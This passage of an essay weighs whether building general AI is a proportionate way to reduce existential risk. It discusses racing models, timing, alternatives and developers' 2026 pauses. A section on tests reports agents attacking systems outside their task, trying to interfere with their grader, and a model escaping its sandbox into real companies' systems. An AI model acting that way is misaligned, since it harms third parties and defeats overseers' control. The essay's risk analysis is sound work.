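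These comparisons favor the developer. In the earlier illustration, general AI doubled the background risk for ten years and then had a 45% chance of cutting it sharply, which reduced the total risk over 50 years from 5% to about 4.4%. A transition risk above about 0.6% would cancel that gain. Most of the forecasts also cover the whole period to 2100, including futures in which safety improves or nobody builds general AI, so a forecaster who gives 10% for the century could, without contradiction, give a much higher figure for a launch tomorrow.

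### Economic models of racing and pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Economists have begun to model the benefits of such a delay and whether competing companies would accept it.

Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The example follows the AI Futures Project's scenario, which begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from there to an AI that beats top experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way.

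In one alternative, the laboratory spends a year on safety research and then follows the same path. Computing power keeps growing during that year, so the laboratory later needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. The risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the laboratory's services over five years.

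If this is even roughly right, racing at full speed imposes far more risk than its benefits justify. A year's delay would add perhaps 0.1% in background risk and remove most of a 75% transition risk. But the result depends heavily on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the model's starting value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%.

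Gan also calculates how productive safety research must be for a regulator to promise both a limit on the monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. Without safety work, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, so the work takes at least about 17 months in total. The laboratory has the original 18 months plus the year's delay, or 30 months, so safety research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed for any plan to keep both promises.

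Whether companies would choose to wait is a separate problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each race, slow down or pause. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed. The firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits.

Two rival firms both race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high, even if no government tells them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster and firms are more patient. It is harder when progress is secret, since a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices.

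In this model, firms can tolerate danger far out of proportion to the public's interest. Suppose profits would grow by 4% a year if both firms raced, and the safety threshold rises at half their top speed. If both firms start at the threshold, pacing is more profitable than racing only if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk above 2% a year. At 1% a year, both firms would earn more by racing, although they would expose everyone to ten times the background risk in the earlier examples. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted society's losses.

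Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market passes a critical size, competition leads firms to race to general AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. A developer's willingness to stake its own future on general AI is therefore weak evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Countries may have more reason to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, pausing is a country's best choice if its rival pauses too and the danger of losing control is large enough. A leader that pauses alone has less time before its rival overtakes it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts this at about 12 months, but that figure is mainly an assumption, because a 12-month catch-up time is one of the targets used to set up the model.

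A developer objecting that it can't wait 23 years if a competitor will overtake it in one is arguing about who should build general AI. This argument doesn't show that building general AI is a proportionate response to pandemics or nuclear war.

### The infringements and the losses left out

A launch that barely improves the odds would fail the proportionality condition, because the benefit must also outweigh infringing people's autonomy and excluding the public from the decision. None of these models includes those considerations. Childress and colleagues offer no unit for measuring them, so the practical solution is to require a clear margin of benefit.

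A developer that waited until the transition risk was 1% might have such a margin. Someone with 40 years left to live at that point would exchange a background risk of about 3.9% for a risk of 1%, and would come out ahead after ten years. That is much closer to the fair exchange of risks that Hansson describes.

Putting a dollar value on the risk shows roughly how large the benefit would have to be. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise concludes that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. Such calculations leave out future generations and whether anyone agreed to the risk.

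Bostrom's life-expectancy threshold leaves out the end of human culture and parents' hopes for their children, as well as future generations. It also leaves out futures that might be worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by a small group that controls obedient AI. Counting any of these would lower the acceptable risk, although some of these harms could also happen without general AI.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show who lives and who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could be read more generally as the expected fraction of people who die at launch. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity would satisfy the formula as long as the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would reject such a launch, which shows that a higher average is not enough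 to make a risk proportionate.

### Bostrom on who gains from speed

Bostrom considers how the best launch date differs between people. The old and the seriously ill may die before a delayed launch, and people with hard lives have less to lose. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, which strengthens his argument.

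Bostrom also considers the view that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life, which would give the young priority and make the best launch date much later. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

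These are reasonable answers to the charge that haste serves only the rich and healthy, but they depend on the cure for ageing. If general AI only removed the background risk, old people would gain the least, because they have the fewest years left to face it. By the same formula, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, someone with 60 years left should accept a transition risk of up to 6%, while someone with 10 years left should accept only up to 1%. A developer that relies on risk reduction therefore can't cite the interests of old people as a reason to hurry.

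Bostrom's argument also assumes that the worst off would get the treatments. He sets aside wider questions about who would gain from general AI, such as whether the leading country would benefit more than others. A poor or dying person's interest in an early launch also cannot replace their consent because, as Bostrom notes, what people want may differ from what would serve their narrow self-interest.

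### Measurements that could change the verdict

Forecasters could make their estimates much more useful by answering conditional questions. They could estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe if a developer launched general AI in 2027, and again if it launched in 2037. They could also estimate the yearly risk from all other sources with and without general AI, using the same definition of catastrophe throughout. Comparing the estimates for the two launch dates would give a rough value for *s*, the rate of safety progress, which largely determines the timing results.

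Direct tests would be better evidence than opinions. Researchers could plant hidden flaws in increasingly capable models and record how many flaws independent teams found each year. If detection improved quickly, a delay would probably achieve a lot. If detection barely improved, or got worse as models became more capable, the case for waiting would need a basis other than steady safety progress.

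If the background risk is 0.07% a year and the transition risk is 5%, launching immediately is best for humanity's survival only if safety improves by less than about 1.3% a year. With a transition risk of 10%, the threshold is about 0.6%. A developer that wants to hurry to reduce existential risk should publish its own estimates of the background risk, the transition risk and the rate of safety improvement, along with the highest transition risk at which it would launch.

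## Necessity and the alternatives to general AI

Even if a developer published those estimates and they showed that the benefits of general AI clearly outweighed its dangers, the project would fail the necessity condition if a morally less troubling alternative could protect people equally well. Allen and Selgelid read the condition as requiring only that no such alternative exists, not that general AI be the only way to reach the goal.

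The necessity condition is hard to apply mainly because it requires judging whether an alternative would work as well as general AI. Nobody knows how effective general AI would be against pandemics or war, and the alternatives differ from it in strength and speed. Bioethicists had the same difficulty when they argued about restaurant food.

### Banning trans fats before the evidence is in

Artificial trans fats come from hardened vegetable oils and contribute to heart disease. By 2010, many state and local governments in the United States had banned them from restaurants. The bioethicist David Resnik objected in *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom* (2010) that these bans could lead to excessive government control over what people eat. He also thought the bans might be unnecessary, because education combined with compulsory labels might work just as well. He admitted that this was an open question,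 but concluded that governments should wait for better evidence about the alternatives.

James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that Resnik had counted the loss of liberty but left out the people who would probably die while governments waited to see whether labels worked.

Allen and Selgelid agree that those deaths matter, but say the 2002 condition doesn't count them. They distinguish infringement costs, which come from implementing a measure, from forgone benefits, which people lose when an effective measure is delayed or never implemented. The condition compares only the infringement costs of equally effective measures, and choosing between such measures forgoes no benefit. Suppose an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit at an infringement cost of 1, while quarantine produces 20 units at a cost of 10. Education has the better ratio of benefit to cost, but quarantine produces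 more benefit. Because the two aren't equally effective, the condition doesn't determine which to choose.

Later evidence suggests that the trans-fat options also differed in effectiveness. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a modelling study for England, estimated that a full ban could halve the trans fats in the national diet, while better labels and voluntary changes to recipes would be at best half as effective. If mainly richer people read the labels, the poorest would benefit little. *Proactive prevention* reports that legislation has reduced consumption more than any other single measure. The alternative Resnik wanted governments to wait for would probably have been weaker and perhaps less fair.

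Taken literally, the condition is easy to meet for anyone proposing the most powerful measure, because no milder measure is equally effective. In 2001, Nancy Kass, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, worded a similar requirement better. She wrote that an agency should choose the option with fewer risks to liberty, privacy and justice, "assuming benefits are not significantly reduced". Under her version, a milder measure can win even if it is slightly less effective, though labels with half the effect of a ban would probably still lose.

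### Choosing the goal

Allen and Selgelid also distinguish an overarching goal from its subgoals. During an outbreak, quarantine slows the spread of disease and medicines help people who are already sick. Both serve the goal of protecting the public, but an agency that could use only the least infringing means to that goal would have to give up one of them. Allen and Selgelid conclude that the condition should apply to each subgoal separately.

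Whether general AI meets the necessity condition depends almost entirely on the goal chosen. If the goal is to end all other existential risks, no vaccine or treaty comes close, and general AI may seem to be the only candidate because what an imagined system might do is being compared with what real measures have done. If the goal is to reduce the risk from pandemics, the alternatives to general AI include air filters, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. For nuclear war, they include arms control and better warning systems.

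A developer could answer that general AI might deal with all these dangers at once, along with others nobody has foreseen. That would be an advantage, because no one can negotiate a treaty about an unknown technology. But some ordinary precautions are also fairly general. Food reserves, for example, would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a crop disease.

Since the subgoals are different, people can pursue all of them together. The fair comparison is therefore between general AI and a package of other measures. A developer can't show that general AI is necessary just by showing that each measure alone leaves most of the risk in place.

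### How good would the package have to be?

In the earlier illustration of a dangerous interim, general AI reduced the total risk from other sources over 50 years from 5% to about 4.4% when the interim lasted ten years. As a rough standard, other measures would match this if they cut the yearly risk by 12% from the start. The table gives the cut they would need under different assumptions, leaving out transition risk.

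| Assumptions about general AI | Matching cut over 50 years | Matching cut over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year interim, 45% chance of success | 12% | 26% |
| 20-year interim, 45% chance of success | None, because general AI raises the total risk | 12% |
| 10-year interim, certain success | 52% | 71% |

Ord's estimates attribute about three of the seven percentage points of non-AI existential risk to engineered pandemics. Reducing the pandemic risk by 29% would cut the non-AI total by 12%, even if nothing else improved. Over a century, the pandemic risk would have to fall by about 62%. But if general AI were certain to succeed, even ending engineered pandemics would reduce the total by less than general AI would.

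The developer's evidence for effectiveness therefore matters for necessity too. A developer with strong evidence that general AI would work could reasonably say that no alternative would be nearly as effective. If it has only plans and early projects, it can't rule out that a much more modest programme would do as well.

### Pandemic defences and arms control

The evidence on pandemic defences is limited too. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that secure models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would undo most of the extra epidemic risk from AI but would not bring the risk below its starting level, so the survey doesn't show that policy can reduce today's risk of extinction.

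Nobody has reliably estimated the cost of a complete set of defences. The moral drawbacks would be small, since screening a DNA order delays a researcher and intrudes a little on privacy, and a better air filter restricts no one. Governments could begin now, although refitting most large buildings would take many years.

Arms control has a longer record of cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the Cold War as proof that rivals can cooperate on a large scale. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives the example of permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union because neither country wanted the other's weapons to go off by accident.

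It is hard to estimate how much these successes lowered the yearly risk, because nobody can count the wars that didn't happen. Other efforts failed, including American plans for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme even after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Treaties are also slow, and any major power can refuse to sign.

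Rendall and colleagues accept that general AI could monitor arms agreements, supply better information and reduce misjudgements in a crisis. But they also expect that a race to build it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. A developer who claims that general AI has an advantage over arms control would have to show that its benefits would come before these harms or be larger than them.

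Some of this work has to happen with or without general AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't just align a superintelligence and leave every other problem to it. For instance, agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will have the most powerful systems. Reforming slow institutions also takes time that people may not have once AI is driving rapid change. If governments need to do these things anyway, general AI should be judged by how much it would add to them.

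### Specialised AI

A developer could also build tools for particular jobs, such as recognising an unfamiliar virus or checking whether a missile warning is real. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools now for negotiation and for advising decision-makers, so that they are widely used before more powerful systems arrive. There is some evidence that such tools could help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study in which existing language models improved political deliberation.

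Specialised tools are likely to arrive sooner than general AI, and a system that only designs air filters can't take over a government. But some specialised tools could still be dangerous. A tool that found submarines could weaken nuclear deterrence, and one that designed viruses to treat infections could help someone design a more harmful virus. Rendall and colleagues report that several writers want developers to favour forms of AI that help defenders more than attackers, but add that more research is needed to establish whether this is possible.

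No one has measured how much of general AI's protective value such tools could provide. They would probably do well at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as designing a vaccine against a known virus. They would help less with persuading two hostile governments to trust each other, but it is far from certain that general AI could do that either.

### A later start

Building general AI later is also an alternative to building it now. In the illustration, a ten-year delay adds about 0.4 percentage points to the existential risk from other sources, because any protection general AI provides against them starts ten years later. If safety research reduces a 10% transition risk by a tenth each year, the same delay lowers it to about 3.5%.

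On the literal wording, launching now would pass because a later start is not equally effective. Kass's wording gives a different answer, though that answer depends on the time horizon. A ten-year wait loses about two-thirds of the protection over 50 years, about 15% over a century, and still less over longer periods. The risk-reduction claim rests mostly on humanity's long-run prospects, so a developer can't easily insist on the 50-year horizon. On these figures, building general AI now is unnecessary, though it may become necessary later.

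The result would change if safety research made almost no progress, less than about 0.4% a year, because the delay would then reduce the transition risk by less than the 0.4 points lost by waiting. Even then, the delay would give governments time to ask people whether they accept the risk.

Delay also works well with the other measures, because every success against other dangers weakens the case for accepting the danger of general AI soon. In the timing model, the best wait was about 27 years for a background risk of 0.07% a year and a transition risk of 10%. If pandemic defences and arms control halved the background risk, the best wait would rise to about 34 years.

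### If rivals will build it anyway

Many people in the industry would call this comparison unrealistic. They argue that if one developer waits, a less careful one will build general AI first, so waiting doesn't avoid the transition risk.

This argument changes the goal. The risk-reduction claim was that general AI would protect against dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but a developer that wants to get ahead of a reckless competitor is trying to reduce the risk from general AI itself. That can be a good reason to act, though it isn't evidence that humanity needs general AI to survive other dangers.

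The new goal has its own arithmetic. Suppose a careless developer would launch with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful one with a 10% risk. If the careful developer joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls by 5 percentage points. But competition may also make both of them hurry. If hurrying adds more than 5 points to each one's risk, the careful developer has made matters worse by joining. In general, joining helps only if

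*w*(*r* − *c*) > *d*,

where *w* is the careful developer's chance of winning, *r* and *c* are the two developers' risks, and *d* is the risk that competition adds.

Every rival can make the same argument. Two companies may each believe that their own risk is 10% and the other's is 20%, and at least one of them is wrong. If an outsider thinks either would launch with a 15% risk, then by that estimate it makes no difference to safety which one wins, and any added haste only does harm. The industry's history supports this worry, since distrust of an existing developer helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

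### Two papers against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the argument as it applies to countries. Its supporters believe that the first country to control general AI could dominate the others, so the United States must do so before China. They model this as a game with numerical payoffs, where higher numbers are better for a country. A country that holds back while its rival races always gets 0.

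| Stage of the paper's argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then assign a lower value to both countries racing because it increases several dangers. Even a perfectly aligned AI could help a dictator seize power, and fear of such an AI could lead a rival to attack first. They also doubt that a small lead would let a country dominate, since spies could steal the leading model and saboteurs could disable the computers that run it.

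With the last row's numbers, a country gains nothing by racing alone. But racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The argument against racing therefore depends on whether restraint can influence the rival. If China would certainly race when the United States did, then on these numbers the United States should hold back only if that lowered the chance of China racing below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so this threshold is just an illustration.

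Rendall and colleagues think restraint would influence rivals, because racing convinces a rival that it must race too. In 2025 they saw little sign that a true race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies released their models openly. In 2026 they still judge that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

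The two papers also propose ways to restrain a rival that is tempted to race. Countries could agree on compulsory safety tests, inspect one another's projects and sanction those that cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more qualified support to deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They concede that this could lead to military escalation and would probably only slow AI down, because better algorithms would eventually remove the need for large data centres that an enemy could attack.

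That concession supports a good reply. Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that a moratorium could hold forever as the necessary hardware becomes widely available. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 general AI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If only one of these projects needs to succeed, restraint by everyone else may leave the decision to the least careful developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on alignment. In Gan's model, one year of safety research reduced the risk of losing control from 75% to 8%, so even a short lead could be valuable.

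Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation that did tolerable damage. It also assumes the American government would care about safety once it was ahead and would not use its monopoly to rule its own citizens. These assumptions are open to serious doubt, but that doesn't show what a careful country should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to take a position on that case, which they consider unrealistic.

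The argument from rivals is strongest when a competitor is close to success, clearly less careful and unmoved by anything others do. A company that relies on this argument should be able to say which competitor it means. It should also commit to using any lead to improve safety, since winning the race would otherwise bring none of the benefits used to justify it. Because a company can't sign treaties or impose sanctions, it should at least support the governments that could.

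### Who has to prove necessity

Childress and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the more troubling measure, but ask only for a good-faith belief that it is necessary and reasons to support that belief. A developer can easily claim good faith, and its leaders and their competitors may all be sincere, so sincerity does little to separate a sound claim from wishful thinking by people with money at stake. The claim has to be judged on the supporting reasons. None of the public statements by Altman and Anthropic described earlier compares general AI with arms control, pandemic defences or specialised tools as a way to reduce existential risk.

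Allen and Selgelid object to placing the burden of proof on either side. If uncertainty about the alternatives delays a useful measure, they say, the people who want the delay should arguably have to justify the lost benefits. A critic also shouldn't be able to block a measure just by saying that something milder might work. They prefer a neutral framework that considers how confident people can be about each option.

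Their second point applies directly to AI. Anyone who says treaties would protect humanity as effectively as general AI should offer evidence, and the available evidence is modest. Their first point is weaker here because the two mistakes differ so much in size. With the illustrative figures, waiting a year too long exposes people to an extra 0.1% risk. Launching a year too early exposes them to an extra 1% risk, because safety research could have lowered the transition risk from 10% to 9% in that year. Even a neutral judge who accepted those numbers would want better evidence for launching than for waiting.

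### Giving the alternatives a fair trial

Researchers could fill some of the gaps fairly cheaply. In the exercise proposed earlier, teams with and without AI respond to a harmless stand-in for a new pathogen. A third team could use tools built only for biology. If that team did nearly as well as a team with the most capable general model, pandemic defence would provide little reason to build anything more general. Forecasters could also estimate how far the background risk would fall if governments spent a fixed sum on direct measures over ten years, and compare that with their estimate for general AI over the same period.

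The claim about rivals can also be tested. Governments could hold trial inspections of each other's data centres to see whether inspectors can detect a large training run that the hosts try to hide. A leading developer could offer to pause if named competitors did the same, with outside inspectors checking that they all complied. This would support the developer's claim that others will race regardless if the competitors refused, and would remove much of the reason for racing if they accepted.

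A developer would have the supportable reasons that the necessity condition requires if well-funded direct measures left most of the background risk in place, specialised tools fell far behind general ones, and further delay no longer made a launch much safer.

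## Least infringement in how general AI is built

Even if the evidence showed that general AI was necessary, a developer could still build it in many ways, some of them much more dangerous to other people than the rest. The least infringement condition limits that choice, just as it forbids a health department that is right to quarantine a ship from holding the passengers a week longer than it needs to.

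### One condition or two?

Childress and colleagues hint at how least infringement might differ from necessity when they write that a coercive measure "must be necessary in degree as well as kind". On one interpretation, necessity determines the kind of measure, such as a tax instead of a ban, and least infringement requires the tax to be as low as the goal allows. Allen and Selgelid give two reasons why this interpretation fails.

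First, a difference of degree can become a difference of kind. A 1,000,000% tax on a sugary drink would raise its price to about $30,000. Hardly anyone could buy one, so the tax would in effect be a ban.

Second, a kind of measure that is usually milder can infringe more in a particular case. Allen and Selgelid imagine a 20% tax on large sugary drinks that applies only in the poorest areas, where obesity is more common, and a nationwide ban on them that prevents just as much obesity. Bans usually restrict people more than taxes do, but this tax puts the whole burden on the people who are already worst off, so the ban arguably infringes less overall.

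An agency therefore has to compare particular measures, whatever their kind, which the necessity condition already requires. A measure meets both the necessity and least infringement conditions if no equally effective alternative infringes less, and otherwise it fails both. Allen and Selgelid conclude that the two conditions are logically equivalent, and they seem to be right, since a shorter quarantine is an alternative to a longer one.

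Wilson and Dawson's reply to Resnik about trans fats raised a different objection. An agency has already weighed liberty when it judges a policy proportionate and necessary, so weighing it again under least infringement looks like double counting. If the condition were used only to choose the least restrictive of several equally good policies, it would be only a tie-breaker.

Allen and Selgelid reply that a policy has to pass every condition, not reach a total score across them, so listing the same requirement twice can't change the verdict. They also deny that the least infringement condition breaks ties. If one policy infringes only liberty, another infringes only justice, and the infringements are equally serious, neither policy is less infringing.

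This reply depends on treating the conditions as strict requirements. Under the scoring approach that Allen and Selgelid prefer, a reckless developer could lose marks twice for the same recklessness. They avoid this in their outline by merging necessity and least infringement into one item.

For AI, the difference of degree is only a convenient way to separate how to build general AI from whether to build it. A developer that chose a needlessly dangerous method would fail the necessity condition too, but both failures would come from the same fault. Kass's framework has a useful test of method, which is whether an agency could modify a programme "in ways that minimize the burdens while not greatly reducing the program's efficacy". This suits AI better than a strict comparison of equally effective measures, because nearly every precaution takes some time or reduces usefulness.

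### Pace and the size of each step

Slowing AI development as a precaution doesn't reduce the danger by itself. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a powerful model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how much more capable the new model is. Spreading the same gains over more months adds to the danger from operation without changing the danger from moving to stronger models.

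Suppose a developer plans five increases in capability, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and operating its models adds 0.2% a month. The total risk is about 9% if the work takes 20 months and about 13% if it takes 40. The slower plan is safer only if researchers use the extra time to cut its total risk by more than about 31%.

Pauses raise the same issue. Gan compares a pause that gives all computing power to customers with one that moves the computing power freed from capability research to safety research. Giving it all to customers keeps the company earning but does nothing to make its next model safer. A developer that announces a pause should therefore also say how it will use its researchers and computers.

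In Gan's model, ten small increases carry the same danger as one large increase of the same total size. The advantage of smaller steps is that the developer can test each model and use the results to decide whether to continue.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now endorse some version of this. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before every new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. The earlier checks matter because a model can do harm before any customer has used it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't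 specify where the first threshold should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The losses from these precautions might be fairly small. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the plan to do safety research first that loses the least value spends 7.5 months on that research, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. With a background risk of 0.07% a year, the delay would add about 0.04 percentage points of existential risk from other sources. By Kass's standard, that is a small loss of efficacy.

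### When to slow down

Bostrom's plan is to build general AI quickly and then pause before deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, because researchers will have the real system to study. Progress would stay fast for about another year, slow for several years and then almost stop. The early gains are so valuable that, in his model, speeding up development to reach them sooner is sometimes best. In one scenario, general AI would be five years away without the speed-up, but the best launch date can come 1.3 years after the start.

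The developer would test the system repeatedly during the pause. In Bostrom's model, the chance of failing a test equals the system's risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. If its risk stayed at 20%, it would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time. Bostrom accepts that such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, though they would usually expose a system that was almost certain to be disastrous. Minimising the danger to others would require much better tests.

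In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that researchers learn most from powerful systems, but he wants to slow down before general AI exists. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the period of rapid learning that Bostrom expects has partly begun, and there is less reason to hurry towards it.

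Amodei called for a slowdown because OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside systems in July and AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second concern has some independent support. In November, the AI safety nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

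Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Häggström thinks Amodei's September proposal is much too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei proposed slowing to about 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell where the edge is, but Amodei hopes tests on current models will find it in time.

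### Tests that reached outside systems

Several AI tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked targets outside their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system that graded them. In a separate cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed and accessed the systems of three real companies.

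Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident and the economic damage was minimal. But he believes more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

These incidents are a serious problem for Bostrom's plan, because two leading developers failed to contain systems much weaker than the one he would hold back for study. A developer that aims to reduce existential risk would do better to show that it can contain today's models before it trains much stronger ones.

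The incidents also show that testing, though a precaution, can infringe other people's interests. The companies whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to be part of the tests. A developer could promise to pay for the investigation and repairs whenever one of its models breaks into someone else's systems. This would fit Childress's view that people who justifiably break a duty may still have to make up for it, and it would give the developer a financial reason to contain its tests.

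### What the developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a preventive measure, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still promises transparency and says it will match its rivals' safety efforts, according to *What’s Happening Now*. But matching rivals is a much weaker standard than minimising risk, because every company could be careless and still meet it.

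Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that this second pause followed a series of security breaches, including unauthorised access to government websites. It adds that, after OpenAI's essay of 30 November, it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

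OpenAI also limited what it released. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that later in September the company shelved the October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

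The shelving is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, since a bad test result stopped a release before customers could use the model. But restricting a release mainly prevents misuse. It does less to address the risk of a model escaping control during training or testing, which is when the summer's incidents occurred.

Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were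 making the same move.

### Does a pause after an incident count?

A duty to minimise danger applies when someone chooses a plan, before anything has gone wrong. A hospital that repairs its ventilation only after an infection has spread through a ward protects its next patients, but it has still failed the earlier ones. Gan similarly points out that once a developer has exceeded a monthly risk limit, pausing late doesn't undo the breach. If the danger is extinction, a developer can't wait for the harm before pausing, because nobody would be left to pause.

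Still, a pause after a small incident can reduce a much larger later risk if the incident reveals a weakness and the developer fixes it before training a stronger model. OpenAI's August pause looks inadequate by this standard. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, one of the breaches behind the second pause happened on 20 September, after the first had ended, so OpenAI had either resumed too soon or not fixed the right problem.

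Anthropic's delay fits the duty better, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The size of the delay is less impressive, since *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for part of the lost time.

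The 14-day wait is weaker still, and Häggström calls it grossly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would add about 12 to 18 months over six generations.

Anthropic therefore isn't following the safer rule that its chief executive proposes for everyone. Unless something prevents it from waiting longer, it fails the least infringement condition by its own standard.

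### The reply about competition

Developers reply that competition prevents it. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

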